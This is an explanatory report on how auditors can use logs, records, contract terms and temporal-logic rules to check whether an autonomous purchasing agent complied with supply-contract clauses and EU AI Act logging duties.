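# Using audit records to show that an autonomous software agent kept to a contract or a legal rule

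## What has to be shown, and how it differs from auditing people

A compliance audit compares what someone did with what a contract or law required. Auditors have long done this for people and firms, using settled methods. They establish which rule applies, collect documents, question staff and report how far the conduct matched the rule. In the 2020s, firms began to hand some of that conduct to software that chooses its own steps. A program may now place orders, answer customers or move personal data between systems, but the firm's duties have not changed. If a customer, regulator or court asks whether the firm met those duties, someone has to show what the software did, and most of the evidence will be computer-generated records.

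### Agents and their records

An agent here is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with little step-by-step direction from a person. The model is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and on its own it can only produce more text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into action. It sends the model instructions and any documents the task needs, then checks the output for a request to use another system. Such a request, known as a tool call, contains the name of a tool, such as "place order", and the details the tool needs, such as the supplier, part, quantity and price. The harness passes the call to the ordering system and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This loop may run a few times or several hundred before the task ends. Nian, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* (2026)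 that agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments in this way.

The operator is the firm or person that deploys the agent, and the contract or law binds the operator. An obligation is anything that a contract or legal rule requires, forbids, or allows only on a condition.

A log is a time-ordered list of events written by one system. The agent's log is usually written by the harness, which records each tool call and, if programmed to, the call's details and result. The audit record is all the material kept for checking conduct: logs, approvals, the configuration files that set the model's version and instructions, and records held by other parties, such as a bank's list of payments.

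Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Auditability is the property of a system that makes this reconstruction possible, and accountability is the ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility if it did not. In their example, an office agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The questions are then what happened, whether it broke policy, and who was responsible. Their thesis that no agent system can be accountable without auditability nearly follows from these definitions. Their judgement that nobody could answer those questions with confidence for most deployed agents is more contestable.

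### An invented purchasing agent

One invented example will serve throughout. A manufacturer buys components from a supplier and has put an agent in charge of the purchasing. The agent reads stock levels and production plans, places orders, matches invoices to deliveries, schedules payments and writes emails. Neither firm exists and the figures are made up. The supply contract has four clauses that matter:

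- Clause A: every order above 10,000 euros needs a named manager's prior approval of that order and amount.
- Clause B: the buyer pays undisputed invoices within 30 days.
- Clause C: the supplier's prices go to no third party.
- Clause D: the buyer uses reasonable endeavours to forecast its needs accurately.

In March the agent's log holds 4,096 events, and among them are 38 orders above 10,000 euros.

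Each clause requires different evidence. For clause A, an auditor must find, for each of the 38 orders, an approval from the right manager that names the order and the amount and is timestamped before the order. The auditor also needs grounds for believing that there were no other orders. Clause B depends on when the buyer received and paid the invoice, and on whether anyone disputed it. The March log cannot always settle this, since a buyer who receives an invoice on 20 March has until 19 April to pay. Clause C prohibits disclosure, so showing that the buyer complied means ruling out a disclosure anywhere in the agent's traffic, including traffic that was never logged. Clause D concerns the quality of an effort, so no single event in the log would fulfil or breach it.

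### How auditors check people

Suppose first that the manufacturer employed a human buyer. An auditor checking the buyer's conduct against the contract would follow rules such as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial statements. The auditor may accept the job only if there are suitable criteria for judging the conduct and the evidence looks obtainable. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. The terms of a contract can serve as criteria even though only the parties may read them, but vague descriptions of expectations cannot. Clause A easily meets these requirements. Clause D, as written, would be hard to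 audit because two competent people could disagree about what counted as a reasonable endeavour in March.

Even good criteria require some judgement. The IAASB gives the example of a firm that complied with nine provisions of a law and failed one. Whether it complied with the law as a whole depends on how much the tenth provision matters. The auditor can also give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the statement under audit is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests otherwise.

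Auditors rely mostly on documents, and they trust some more than others. ISAE 3000 ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the firm, and so does *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Both also rank evidence the auditor obtained directly above evidence received second-hand. In an audit of the human buyer, the supplier's copy of an order and the bank's record of a payment therefore count for more than the buyer's own spreadsheet. An auditor can also write to an outside party and receive the reply directly, a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* mentions using it with customers to check the terms of a contract and the absence of side agreements. The IAASB warns that this ranking of sources has exceptions, since an outside source may be ill-informed or have an interest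 in the answer, as a supplier in a dispute with the manufacturer would.

Inside the firm, the auditor relies on the separation of duties. In its common form, which Zhao (2026) describes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one person approves a payment, a different person makes it, and the firm keeps an independent record of the approval. To hide an unapproved order, a buyer would have to falsify a record that somebody else controls or persuade that person to join in. This makes concealment harder but not impossible, since people do sometimes collude.

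Once the auditor has the documents, they still have to test for occurrence and completeness. The wording comes from ISA 315 (Revised 2019), the international standard on identifying the risk of misstatement. The accountancy body ACCA reproduces the standard's list of assertions. Occurrence means that the transactions in the books happened and belong to the firm. Completeness means that the books contain every transaction that ought to be there. To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an order in the buyer's books and looks for the supplier's acceptance or the delivery note. To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting outside the books, perhaps with the goods that arrived at the warehouse, and looking for the matching order.

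*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, explains that no matter how many recorded items an auditor samples, the sample will not reveal items that were never recorded. An auditor can instead look for missing sales by sampling shipping documents, and for missing purchases by sampling later cash payments.

An auditor who samples examines only some of the items and infers something about the rest. If the auditor checks every twentieth item of a thousand and finds overstatements totalling $3,000 in those 50, the projection for the whole thousand is $60,000. The PCAOB justifies the uncertainty by weighing the time and expense of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion would do. The uncertainty is large for a clause that a single exception can breach. If exactly one of the 38 orders lacked approval and the auditor drew ten at random, the chance of missing it would be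 28 in 38, or about 74 per cent.

Finally, the auditor questions people, for example by asking a buyer why two orders of 9,000 euros, each just under the limit in clause A, went to the same supplier on one afternoon. The buyer may have a good answer, or may give one that leads to another document. Auditors do not rely on such answers alone. The PCAOB treats questioning a company's own staff as insufficient by itself, and the IAASB takes the same view of written statements from management.

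But the answers carry some weight, partly because lying can be a crime. In the United Kingdom, section 501 of the Companies Act, in *Part 16 Audit*, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give a company's auditor materially misleading information that the auditor is entitled to require. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Ireland's equivalent, in the *Companies Act 2014*, expressly covers any employee. These offences protect the auditors of company accounts, so a consultant checking a supply contract would have to rely on duties under the contract or, ultimately, on a witness's oath in court. The threat of prosecution may also be weak in practice. ICAEW's *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article from the English chartered accountants' institute, described the British provisions as a dead letter for lack of successful prosecutions.

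### What changes when the buyer is an agent

When an agent takes the buyer's place, the first thing lost is the independence of the documents. Zhao observes that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, and an agent often records its own approvals as well. In the purchasing example, one harness could send the order, show the manager an "approve" button, record that someone pressed it, and write the log that an auditor later reads. With people, at least two employees would normally do those jobs.

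The difference is one of degree. Human buyers also keep their own files, and some of the agent's actions are recorded elsewhere without anyone arranging it, such as the order in the supplier's records and the payment in the bank's. But if the agent, for example, pastes the supplier's price list into a query to an outside search service, the manufacturer may have no evidence of it beyond the harness's log. To have more, it would need to have arranged for a second writer, which is a system outside the control of the agent and its harness that records the same actions.

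The second loss is the interview. An auditor can ask the agent about the two orders of 9,000 euros and get a fluent reply, but the model generates that reply afresh from the question and whatever parts of the log the harness supplies. The reply may fit the log perfectly and still have nothing to do with what led to the orders. It may still help the auditor decide where to look, but it is not testimony, because the British offence applies to a "person" and a program cannot be imprisoned for a false statement. The auditor can still question the manager who approved orders and the engineers who set up the harness, whose duties are unchanged. They can describe the agent's instructions and permissions, but they may know no more than the auditor about why a particular order went out.

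Gaps in the record matter more when the auditor can't interview the agent. An auditor who finds a gap in a human buyer's file can ask the buyer what happened and then look for evidence to support the answer. If an agent took a step that no system recorded at the time, it may be impossible to recover. Nian and colleagues report that existing tools often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them only weakly. A purchasing log might therefore show an approved order but not that a check had blocked an earlier version of it.

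The agent is not liable either. It has no property from which to pay damages. The supplier brings any claim for a broken clause against the manufacturer, which may then try to recover its loss from its software vendor or its own staff.

Auditing a software agent also has two advantages. Software can log every tool call, and for many rules it can also check every entry. The PCAOB already lists, among the situations that suit a 100 per cent examination, a procedure that can be automated effectively and applied to the entire population. The extra work at run time seems small. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a system that examined each action before it ran and kept a tamper-evident record, meaning one in which later changes can be detected. If each of the 4,096 events in March were delayed that long, the total would be about 34 seconds. A program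 can also easily check all 38 large orders against their approvals, which removes the 74 per cent chance of missing the one bad order.

Testing every entry removes only the error that comes from sampling. An auditor can apply a test to every item and still miss a breach because the test was the wrong one, which the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk. A program that reads all 4,096 entries has not tested whether the agent also placed an order that was never recorded, and it has no obvious way to decide whether the agent kept to clause D.

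The other gain is that an auditor can run the agent again. Auditors of people can do something similar but more limited, called reperformance, in which they repeat a procedure that the firm's staff carried out. They cannot return the buyer to the state of mind in which the original decision was made. With an agent they can come much closer, provided the operator kept the model version, the instructions and the inputs. They load these, connect the harness to a dummy ordering system so that no real order goes out, and repeat the run fifty times, perhaps changing the price from 9,000 to 11,000 euros to see whether the agent then asks for approval. The match is seldom exact, because many models generate text partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old version, or the supplier's website may have changed. If the agent asked for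 approval in all fifty reruns, that would be good evidence of how it usually behaves in that situation, but it would not show whether the agent asked on the day in question.

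## Which records laws, standards and contracts require

An auditor can check all 38 large orders, or rerun the agent, only if the manufacturer kept the necessary material. Few record-keeping rules mention agents, so whether the manufacturer had to keep anything depends mainly on what the agent was doing. An operator first checks the rules for the activity itself, which apply whether a person or a program does it, and then checks whether the EU's AI Act adds to them. It checks contracts last, because they can fill gaps the law leaves.

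For the manufacturer, the first rules to check are in bookkeeping law. A German firm, for example, must keep invoices and other accounting vouchers for eight years and business letters for six. An order that the agent emails is a business letter even though no person typed it. These rules probably do not cover the harness's log of tool calls, which an auditor would check for a leak of prices under clause C.

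### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. Buying components is in neither list, so the logging requirement probably doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, though it would apply to an agent that decided applications for consumer loans.

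The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the basic rule, which concerns design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
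- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, called the operator in this report, is the firm that uses the system. A firm that builds its own agent can be both.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other system, the provider must work out which events matter. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. A log could serve all three of the article's purposes well and still lack a record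 of the manager's approval that a contract required.

Providers and deployers have a separate duty to keep automatically generated logs, set out for providers in the text of activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and for deployers in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

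The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If a vendor hosts the harness and its log, the deployer may have little to keep and no right under Article 26(6) to demand a copy. The six-month retention period is also short for a dispute. If the Act did apply to the purchasing agent, the manufacturer might delete the March log in October, while the supplier would have at least three years to sue in Germany and usually six in England.

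A deployer may also have to prove that it kept the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists that proof among the evidence that small firms tend to lack. The list also includes a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, and an organisation chart is not enough to meet this requirement.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Its preamble lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance had become harder than expected.

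Systems already in service on those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, and operators replace models often, so they would be unwise to rely on this exemption for long.

### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs

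Vendors often present tamper-evident logs as the way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's product page, *EU AI Act Article 12*, offers "immutable audit traces" with hash chaining, which links each entry to the one before so that later edits can be detected. A blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), says that most law-firm guidance reads the article similarly, but notes that the Act sets no technical standard for automatic recording. The amendment has since made the date in the post's title obsolete.

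The wording does not support the vendors. Article 12 requires a system to be capable of recording certain events. Neither Article 12 nor the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26(6) require that anyone be able to detect a later change to the record. An internet standards draft that Zhao quotes does state that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but such a draft creates no legal duty.

A reasonable argument for some protection is that a log anyone can rewrite offers poor traceability, and Article 15 of the Act separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. But that argument supports access controls and backups as much as it supports hash chains, so Article 12 is a weak reason to buy a tamper-evident log. An operator that expects a dispute may still have good reasons to buy one.

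### The logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this standard supplies the technical specification and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act.

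In June 2026 neither the international standard nor the European one was final. The international text was at final draft, and the European text was at enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, gave 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, gave 14 June 2027 for its European adoption. On that timetable, providers would have about six months with the published texts before the December 2027 deadline. Following a standard is voluntary, and doing so creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU cites the standard in the Official Journal.

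The European draft is useful even to firms outside the Act. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event. For the manufacturer, that would include an invoice still unpaid on day 31. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would extend log retention until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. It also has a clause on log protection and privacy, so the finished standard may give vendors a better argument than Article 12 does.

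However, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough to verify that the system that ran was the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. The purchasing agent could pass that test and still place an order without approval.

### Rules that already bind

Some industries have had stricter record rules for years. The table compares the AI Act with three of them: SEC Rule 17a-4 for US brokers, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 for firms that use high-frequency algorithmic trading, and Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination.

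| Rule | What the firm keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatically generated logs under its control | At least six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Communications about its business, and order records | Three years; six for ledgers and some other books |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Details of every order placed | Five years |
| Regulation B | Credit applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months for consumer credit |

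The rules differ in what they require as well as in how long records must be kept. The broker rule guards against altered records by requiring brokers either to store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or to use a system whose time-stamped audit trail allows the original to be recreated. The trading regulation requires a record of each material change to the trading software, including who made it and who approved it. An auditor would need the same kind of change history to rerun an agent.

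US credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to explain why, so the lender needs records that support the explanation. The stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports that the US consumer finance regulator warned lenders in 2023 against using stock reasons for decisions made with AI, then withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The duty remains in Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments did not change it.

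Guda and colleagues also describe an agent system they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged its tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could match them to individual applications. The remedy was to attach the same case number to every call made for an application. The manual process it replaced had also been unreliable, because reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes.

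For brokers, it is harder to decide which of an agent's outputs are records. Under Rule 17a-4, a communication is a record if it relates to the firm's "business as such". An agent's email to a client about a trade plainly does, but a search query or a discarded draft is less clear. An agent also produces far more queries and drafts than a person does.

Regulators' statements in 2026 have helped only a little. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, treated agents as a separate topic for the first time in its 2026 oversight report. Guda and colleagues quote its position that firms "remain responsible for recommendations and decisions influenced by GenAI" and its suggestion of guardrails on what agents do. The report creates no new rules, so they overstate its force when they call the guardrails mandatory. The quoted passages concern supervision and don't settle whether a discarded draft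 is a record.

In April 2026, US banking regulators issued revised guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must therefore use their general risk management to decide what to document. A cautious firm would keep anything an agent sends outside the firm or uses to make a decision about a customer, and record why it discarded the rest.

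Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a conference the country organised that May, includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. Bengio and colleagues present it as a scientific document rather than policy, so it creates no duty to keep records. A customer could still write the principles into a contract.

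### How long is too long

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. These limits apply to the purchasing log, which contains managers' names, the addresses of the supplier's staff and whatever those people wrote in their emails. The AI Act does not override the limits, since both its retention articles allow data-protection law to set a different period. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Six months is a sensible starting point for high-risk systems, but a firm that keeps personal data for longer needs a reason.

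A possible lawsuit can justify keeping data, because the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a firm needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The manufacturer could readily justify keeping the 38 orders and their approvals until the supplier's time to sue runs out, but it would struggle to justify keeping every draft email that long in case one matters. The practical solution is to set a separate retention period for each kind of record and suspend deletion as soon as a dispute arises.

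A firm can also reduce the personal data that enters the log. In the credit system that Guda and colleagues built, the model never received the applicant's documents. Software extracted the necessary fields and replaced identifying details with tokens, and the table linking tokens to names stayed inside the firm's environment. But unusual cases did not fit the fixed fields and had to go to human reviewers.

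Clause C is the hardest case. An auditor needs the full text of the agent's outgoing messages, and once the manufacturer deletes that text, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true. Names matter much less than prices here, so the manufacturer could remove the names from old messages and keep the rest.

### What a contract can add

Since the AI Act probably does not cover the purchasing agent and bookkeeping law covers only part of its activity, the supplier's best protection is the contract. Zhao's worksheet for making a claim checkable includes each record the auditor will need, the system that writes it and the people who supply it. Two firms can agree the same things before the first order. For the purchasing example, the terms might read:

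1. **Records.** For every order its agent places, the buyer keeps the order as sent, any approval under clause A, the invoice with its date of receipt, and proof of payment. It also keeps the agent's log, the full text of everything the agent sends outside the firm, and a history of the agent's model versions and instructions.
2. **Separate systems.** The approval system and the email gateway write their own records, and the agent has no permission to change them.
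3. **Retention.** The buyer keeps these records for four years, except that it may delete the text of outgoing messages after twelve months. If either party gives notice of a dispute, the buyer keeps everything relevant until the dispute ends.
4. **Access.** Within ten working days of a written request, the buyer supplies the records for the orders or dates requested, in a common machine-readable format.
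5. **Audit.** Once a year, and whenever the supplier has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, an independent auditor may take records directly from the systems that wrote them. The auditor reports findings to the supplier but does not pass on other suppliers' prices.
6. **Vendors.** The buyer obtains from every firm that hosts the agent, its model or its log the rights it needs to meet these terms. Those firms may process the supplier's prices only for that service and under a written duty of confidence.
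7. **Missing records.** If the buyer cannot produce the approval for an order above 10,000 euros, both parties treat the order as unapproved unless the buyer proves otherwise.

The four years in term 3 suit a German contract. The ordinary limitation period there is three years but normally starts at the end of the calendar year, so a claim about a March order can last for three years and nine months. An English contract would need more than six years. The twelve months for message text are a compromise with data protection, and they mean the supplier has to raise a suspected leak of prices fairly quickly.

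Term 6 solves a problem the original contract may have created by accident. If the agent uses a model on an outside vendor's servers, the harness sends that vendor the supplier's prices whenever the task includes them. Read literally, clause C forbids this, as well as storing the log with an outside host or showing it to an auditor. The parties should amend clause C to permit these disclosures and to hold the auditor to the same duty of confidence as the vendors.

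The buyer is likely to resist term 7. Without it, the supplier would normally have to prove the breach, and a gap in the buyer's own records could help the buyer. In Zhao's invented case, a firm loses an hour of its authorisation log in a storage migration, and nobody can tell whether one email had the required approval. Term 7 would make the party that ran the storage bear the consequences of such an accident. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce the term if it is hidden among standard terms, so the parties should negotiate it individually. A buyer that finds it too harsh could offer a weaker version, under which a missing approval entitles the supplier to an audit at the buyer's expense.

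## Turning a clause or rule into a claim that can be tested

Even if the two firms sign those terms and the manufacturer keeps every record they list, an auditor could not check the sentence "our agent gets approval for large orders", because it leaves open which orders are large, who may approve them and where an approval would appear. Someone has to rewrite it, starting from the clause itself, so that two auditors with the same records would reach the same verdict.

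### Taking the clause apart

An obligation has up to six parts: the person it binds, the event that triggers it, the act it requires or forbids, the deadline, the exceptions, and what the person owes after a breach. All four clauses of the supply contract bind the buyer, and none specifies what the buyer owes after a breach. The table lists the other parts of each clause.

| Clause | Trigger | Act | Deadline | Exceptions |
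|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An order above 10,000 euros | Get a named manager's approval of that order and amount | Before the order | None |
| B | An invoice | Pay it | 30 days | Disputed invoices |
| C | Any communication with a third party | Do not disclose the supplier's prices | None | None, until the parties add vendors and auditors |
| D | None | Use reasonable endeavours to forecast accurately | None | Whatever "reasonable" excuses |

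Turning a clause into a testable claim also exposes gaps in its wording. Clause B sets no start date for its 30 days. The natural choice is the day the invoice is received, but a buyer could argue for the day the goods are delivered. Clause A leaves open whether the 10,000 euros include VAT. Whoever drafts the claim has to fill each gap and record the choice, since the supplier may later dispute it.

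When a contract has only two parties, it is easy to overlook whom a clause binds. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models draft formal versions of GDPR articles for people to review. In one invented case, a manufacturer's outside health provider lawfully processed workers' medical data. The draft rule treated the whole health programme as a single actor, so the exception for health professionals also covered the manufacturer's HR department, which wanted anxiety scores and medication records. The same mistake in clause C would turn permission to send prices to a model vendor into permission for the vendor to pass them on.

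### Fixing the claim before the check

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

For the manufacturer's sentence about large orders, suppose that managers now approve orders in a separate authorisation system. Each approval there produces a grant, a recorded permission that names what the agent may do. The claim could then read:

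| Element | Entry for March |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Clause A of the supply contract as signed. Each order above 10,000 euros, excluding VAT, needs a grant that names the order and the amount. A manager on the agreed list must have approved it, from the manager's own account, before the agent placed the order. |
| Actions and period | Every order above 10,000 euros that the agent placed with the supplier from 1 to 31 March |
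| Records and writers | The agent's log, from the harness; the grant log, from the authorisation system; the list of orders received, from the supplier |
| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

The second row covers "every order" and not "the 38 orders", because 38 is only the number in the agent's own log. The decision rule follows Zhao's definitions:

- The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish that at least one order in scope broke the rule.
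- It is **supported** if there is evidence that the records captured every order in scope, and each of those orders complied.
- Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record.

Each order is judged separately as compliant, in violation or undecidable. Suppose 36 of the 38 orders have matching grants. For the 37th, worth 12,400 euros, the only record of approval is a click on an "approve" button that the harness displayed and logged. If the grant log is complete, that order violates clause A and makes the claim false, regardless of the other orders. The last order dates from a day for which the authorisation system's log was lost. It is undecidable because a manager may have approved it in the lost hours. If the 12,400-euro order had complied, this gap would have made the whole claim undecidable.

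"Complete" here means covering the whole period when a manager could have approved the order, which may start well before 1 March. The supplier's list is for finding orders missing from the agent's log. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no sound rule can return "supported" from the agent's own records alone.

The contract may specify what happens when records are missing, as the suggested term does. The auditor should still report "undecidable", because that term determines who bears the loss and doesn't show what the manager did.

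The verdict also doesn't show how many orders were bad. One bad order in 38 contradicts the claim, and so do 38, so the auditor should report the number as well. The claim is also usually narrower than the sentence it replaces. Zhao's example starts with "a person approves every external email" and ends with a claim that covers only emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of the policy, and allows a single approval for a batch. An operator that passes this narrow test but still advertises the broad sentence overstates its result.

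### Writing the rule as a formula

Careful English is enough when there are only 38 orders to check. A formula is worth writing when a program has to apply the rule to thousands of events, or when the timing is complicated. The usual choice is temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic to statements that may be true at one time and false at another. It applies to a trace, the time-ordered sequence of events from one run or period.

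Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, use a version that writes its operators as words. Besides the familiar AND, OR, NOT and IMPLIES, it has these:

- ALWAYS p: p is true now and at every later point.
- ONCE p: p is true now or was true at some earlier point.
- EVENTUALLY p: p is true now or will be at some later point.
- FORALL x and EXISTS x: the statement that follows is true for every x, or for at least one.

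The logic is "metric", meaning its operators can include a time limit. For example, EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] p means that p becomes true within the next 30 days.

Hublet and colleagues illustrate it with a privacy rule, that any use of personal data must follow the user's consent. Clause A has the same shape, with an order in place of the use and an approval in place of the consent:

```
ALWAYS FORALL order, amount.
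  (places(order, amount) AND amount > 10000)
  IMPLIES
  ONCE (EXISTS manager.
          listed(manager) AND approves(manager, order, amount))
```

In plain English, the claim is that whenever the agent places an order for more than 10,000 euros, a listed manager has approved that order for that amount, either earlier or at that moment.

Reading the rule aloud shows that ONCE includes the present moment, while clause A requires *prior* approval. If the systems record time only to the minute, an approval given twenty seconds after the order could pass. The rule should therefore require a strictly earlier approval, and the logs need finer timestamps. The placement of "listed(manager)" also affects the result. Inside the ONCE brackets, it tests whether the manager was on the list when approving. Outside them, it would test the list at the time of the order, so an order placed on Wednesday would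 fail if the manager approved it on Monday and left the firm on Tuesday. A lawyer should choose between the two tests.

Clause B looks forward:

```
ALWAYS FORALL invoice.
  receives(invoice)
  IMPLIES
  EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] (pays(invoice) OR disputes(invoice))
```

In words, the claim is that whenever the buyer receives an invoice, the buyer pays or disputes it within 30 days. Under this version, disputing an invoice within that time permanently releases the buyer from having to pay it, even if the parties settle the dispute on day 35. Clause B has no rule for payment after a settlement, so the parties would have to agree on one, perhaps allowing another 30 days from the settlement.

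An auditor can't always tell on the day of the check whether an agent has kept a rule about future actions. If an invoice is received on 20 March, the buyer complies as soon as it pays, but a violation is certain only after 19 April. An auditor who reads the trace on 31 March and finds no payment can't yet report either compliance or a violation. In *AgentLTL*, a framework for checking agents' tool calls against temporal rules, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) point out that nothing can refute an "eventually" rule, which has no time limit, until the run ends. A purchasing agent that runs all year might never reach that point. For clause B, the sensible claim covers invoices received in March, and the auditor checks it on 1 May or later, because an invoice received on 31 March falls due on 30 April. Clause A involves no such wait, because the auditor can check whether approval came before the order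 as soon as the order is placed.

### Clauses that events alone cannot settle

Clause C is also short as a formula:

```
ALWAYS FORALL message, recipient.
  (sends(message, recipient) AND third_party(recipient))
  IMPLIES NOT contains_supplier_price(message)
```

The last term is the difficult one to test. A log can show that the agent wrote "4.20 euros per unit" to another firm, but not, by itself, whether the figure came from the supplier's price list, a competitor's quotation or a public catalogue. Testing the claim also requires knowing which documents the model had been given when it wrote the message and which prices were in them.

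An auditor could adapt a check by Elkoussy and Perez. To catch invented facts, their software extracts the identifiers, file paths and numbers from an agent's answer and looks for each one in the results the agent's tools returned. For clause C, the auditor would take the numbers from each outgoing message and look for them among the supplier's prices that the agent had read. This would catch a pasted price list but miss "about 5 per cent below last year's price", and it would raise false alarms whenever two suppliers charged the same. According to Zhao, rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", cannot be decided from log fields, so a person has to judge the doubtful messages. A single clear disclosure contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires a complete set of messages and confidence in whoever read them.

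No formula preserves the meaning of Clause D, so a good translator should refuse to formalise it. At least one automated translator is instructed to refuse in such cases. The prompt in *VIGIL* (2026), a system that turns written policies for agents into formal rules, requires the model to answer "Unsupported" when it cannot tie a rule to the recorded facts. Nguyen and colleagues found that models formalise explicit triggers fairly reliably but make mistakes on duties that vary with risk and on breaches by omission, both of which Clause D involves.

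The parties could replace the duty to use reasonable endeavours with something measurable, such as a duty to send a three-month forecast by the fifth of each month, based on the current production plan. A program could check that easily, but it is a different obligation, because a careless forecast sent on the fourth would meet it and an excellent one sent on the sixth would not. Unless the parties amend the contract, the dates and contents of the forecasts are only evidence, and a person has to decide whether the endeavours were reasonable.

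### Exceptions and duties after a breach

The formula for clause B handles the clause's exception by adding "OR disputes". That works for one exception, but a statute may have a dozen, some with exceptions of their own, and a formula that puts them all in one condition soon becomes unreadable.

Legal logics therefore keep the rule and its exceptions apart. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025), Horner, Mateis and colleagues describe one that allows a stronger rule to override a weaker one. They apply it to an Australian telecoms code on closing customers' complaints. In simplified form, two of the rules are:

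```
complaint                  =>  [O] not close
complaint, consent         =>  [P] close
```

[O] marks an obligation and [P] a permission. When the customer has consented, both rules apply and conflict, so the drafter adds a separate statement that the second prevails. An amended clause C would follow the same pattern, with a general ban on sending prices to third parties and a stronger rule that permits disclosing them to a model vendor under a duty of confidence.

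Such systems can mislead an auditor when records are missing. The rule format that Nguyen and colleagues use treats any fact missing from the list as not established. If the buyer disputed an invoice and then lost the email, the program finds no exception and reports a breach. That may be the right outcome in court, where the buyer may have to prove the dispute, but in an audit the correct verdict is "undecidable". The program therefore needs a third value for facts whose records are missing.

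Once the buyer misses the day-30 deadline, the formula for clause B stays false, so it doesn't distinguish a buyer who pays with interest on day 40 from one who never pays. The logic that Horner and colleagues use has compensatory obligations, which arise when someone breaks a primary obligation. An auditor can get the same effect with a second claim. EU law normally entitles a supplier to interest on late payments between businesses, so the second claim would be that the buyer paid interest on every late invoice. A buyer who pays with interest on day 40 then fails the first claim but meets the second.

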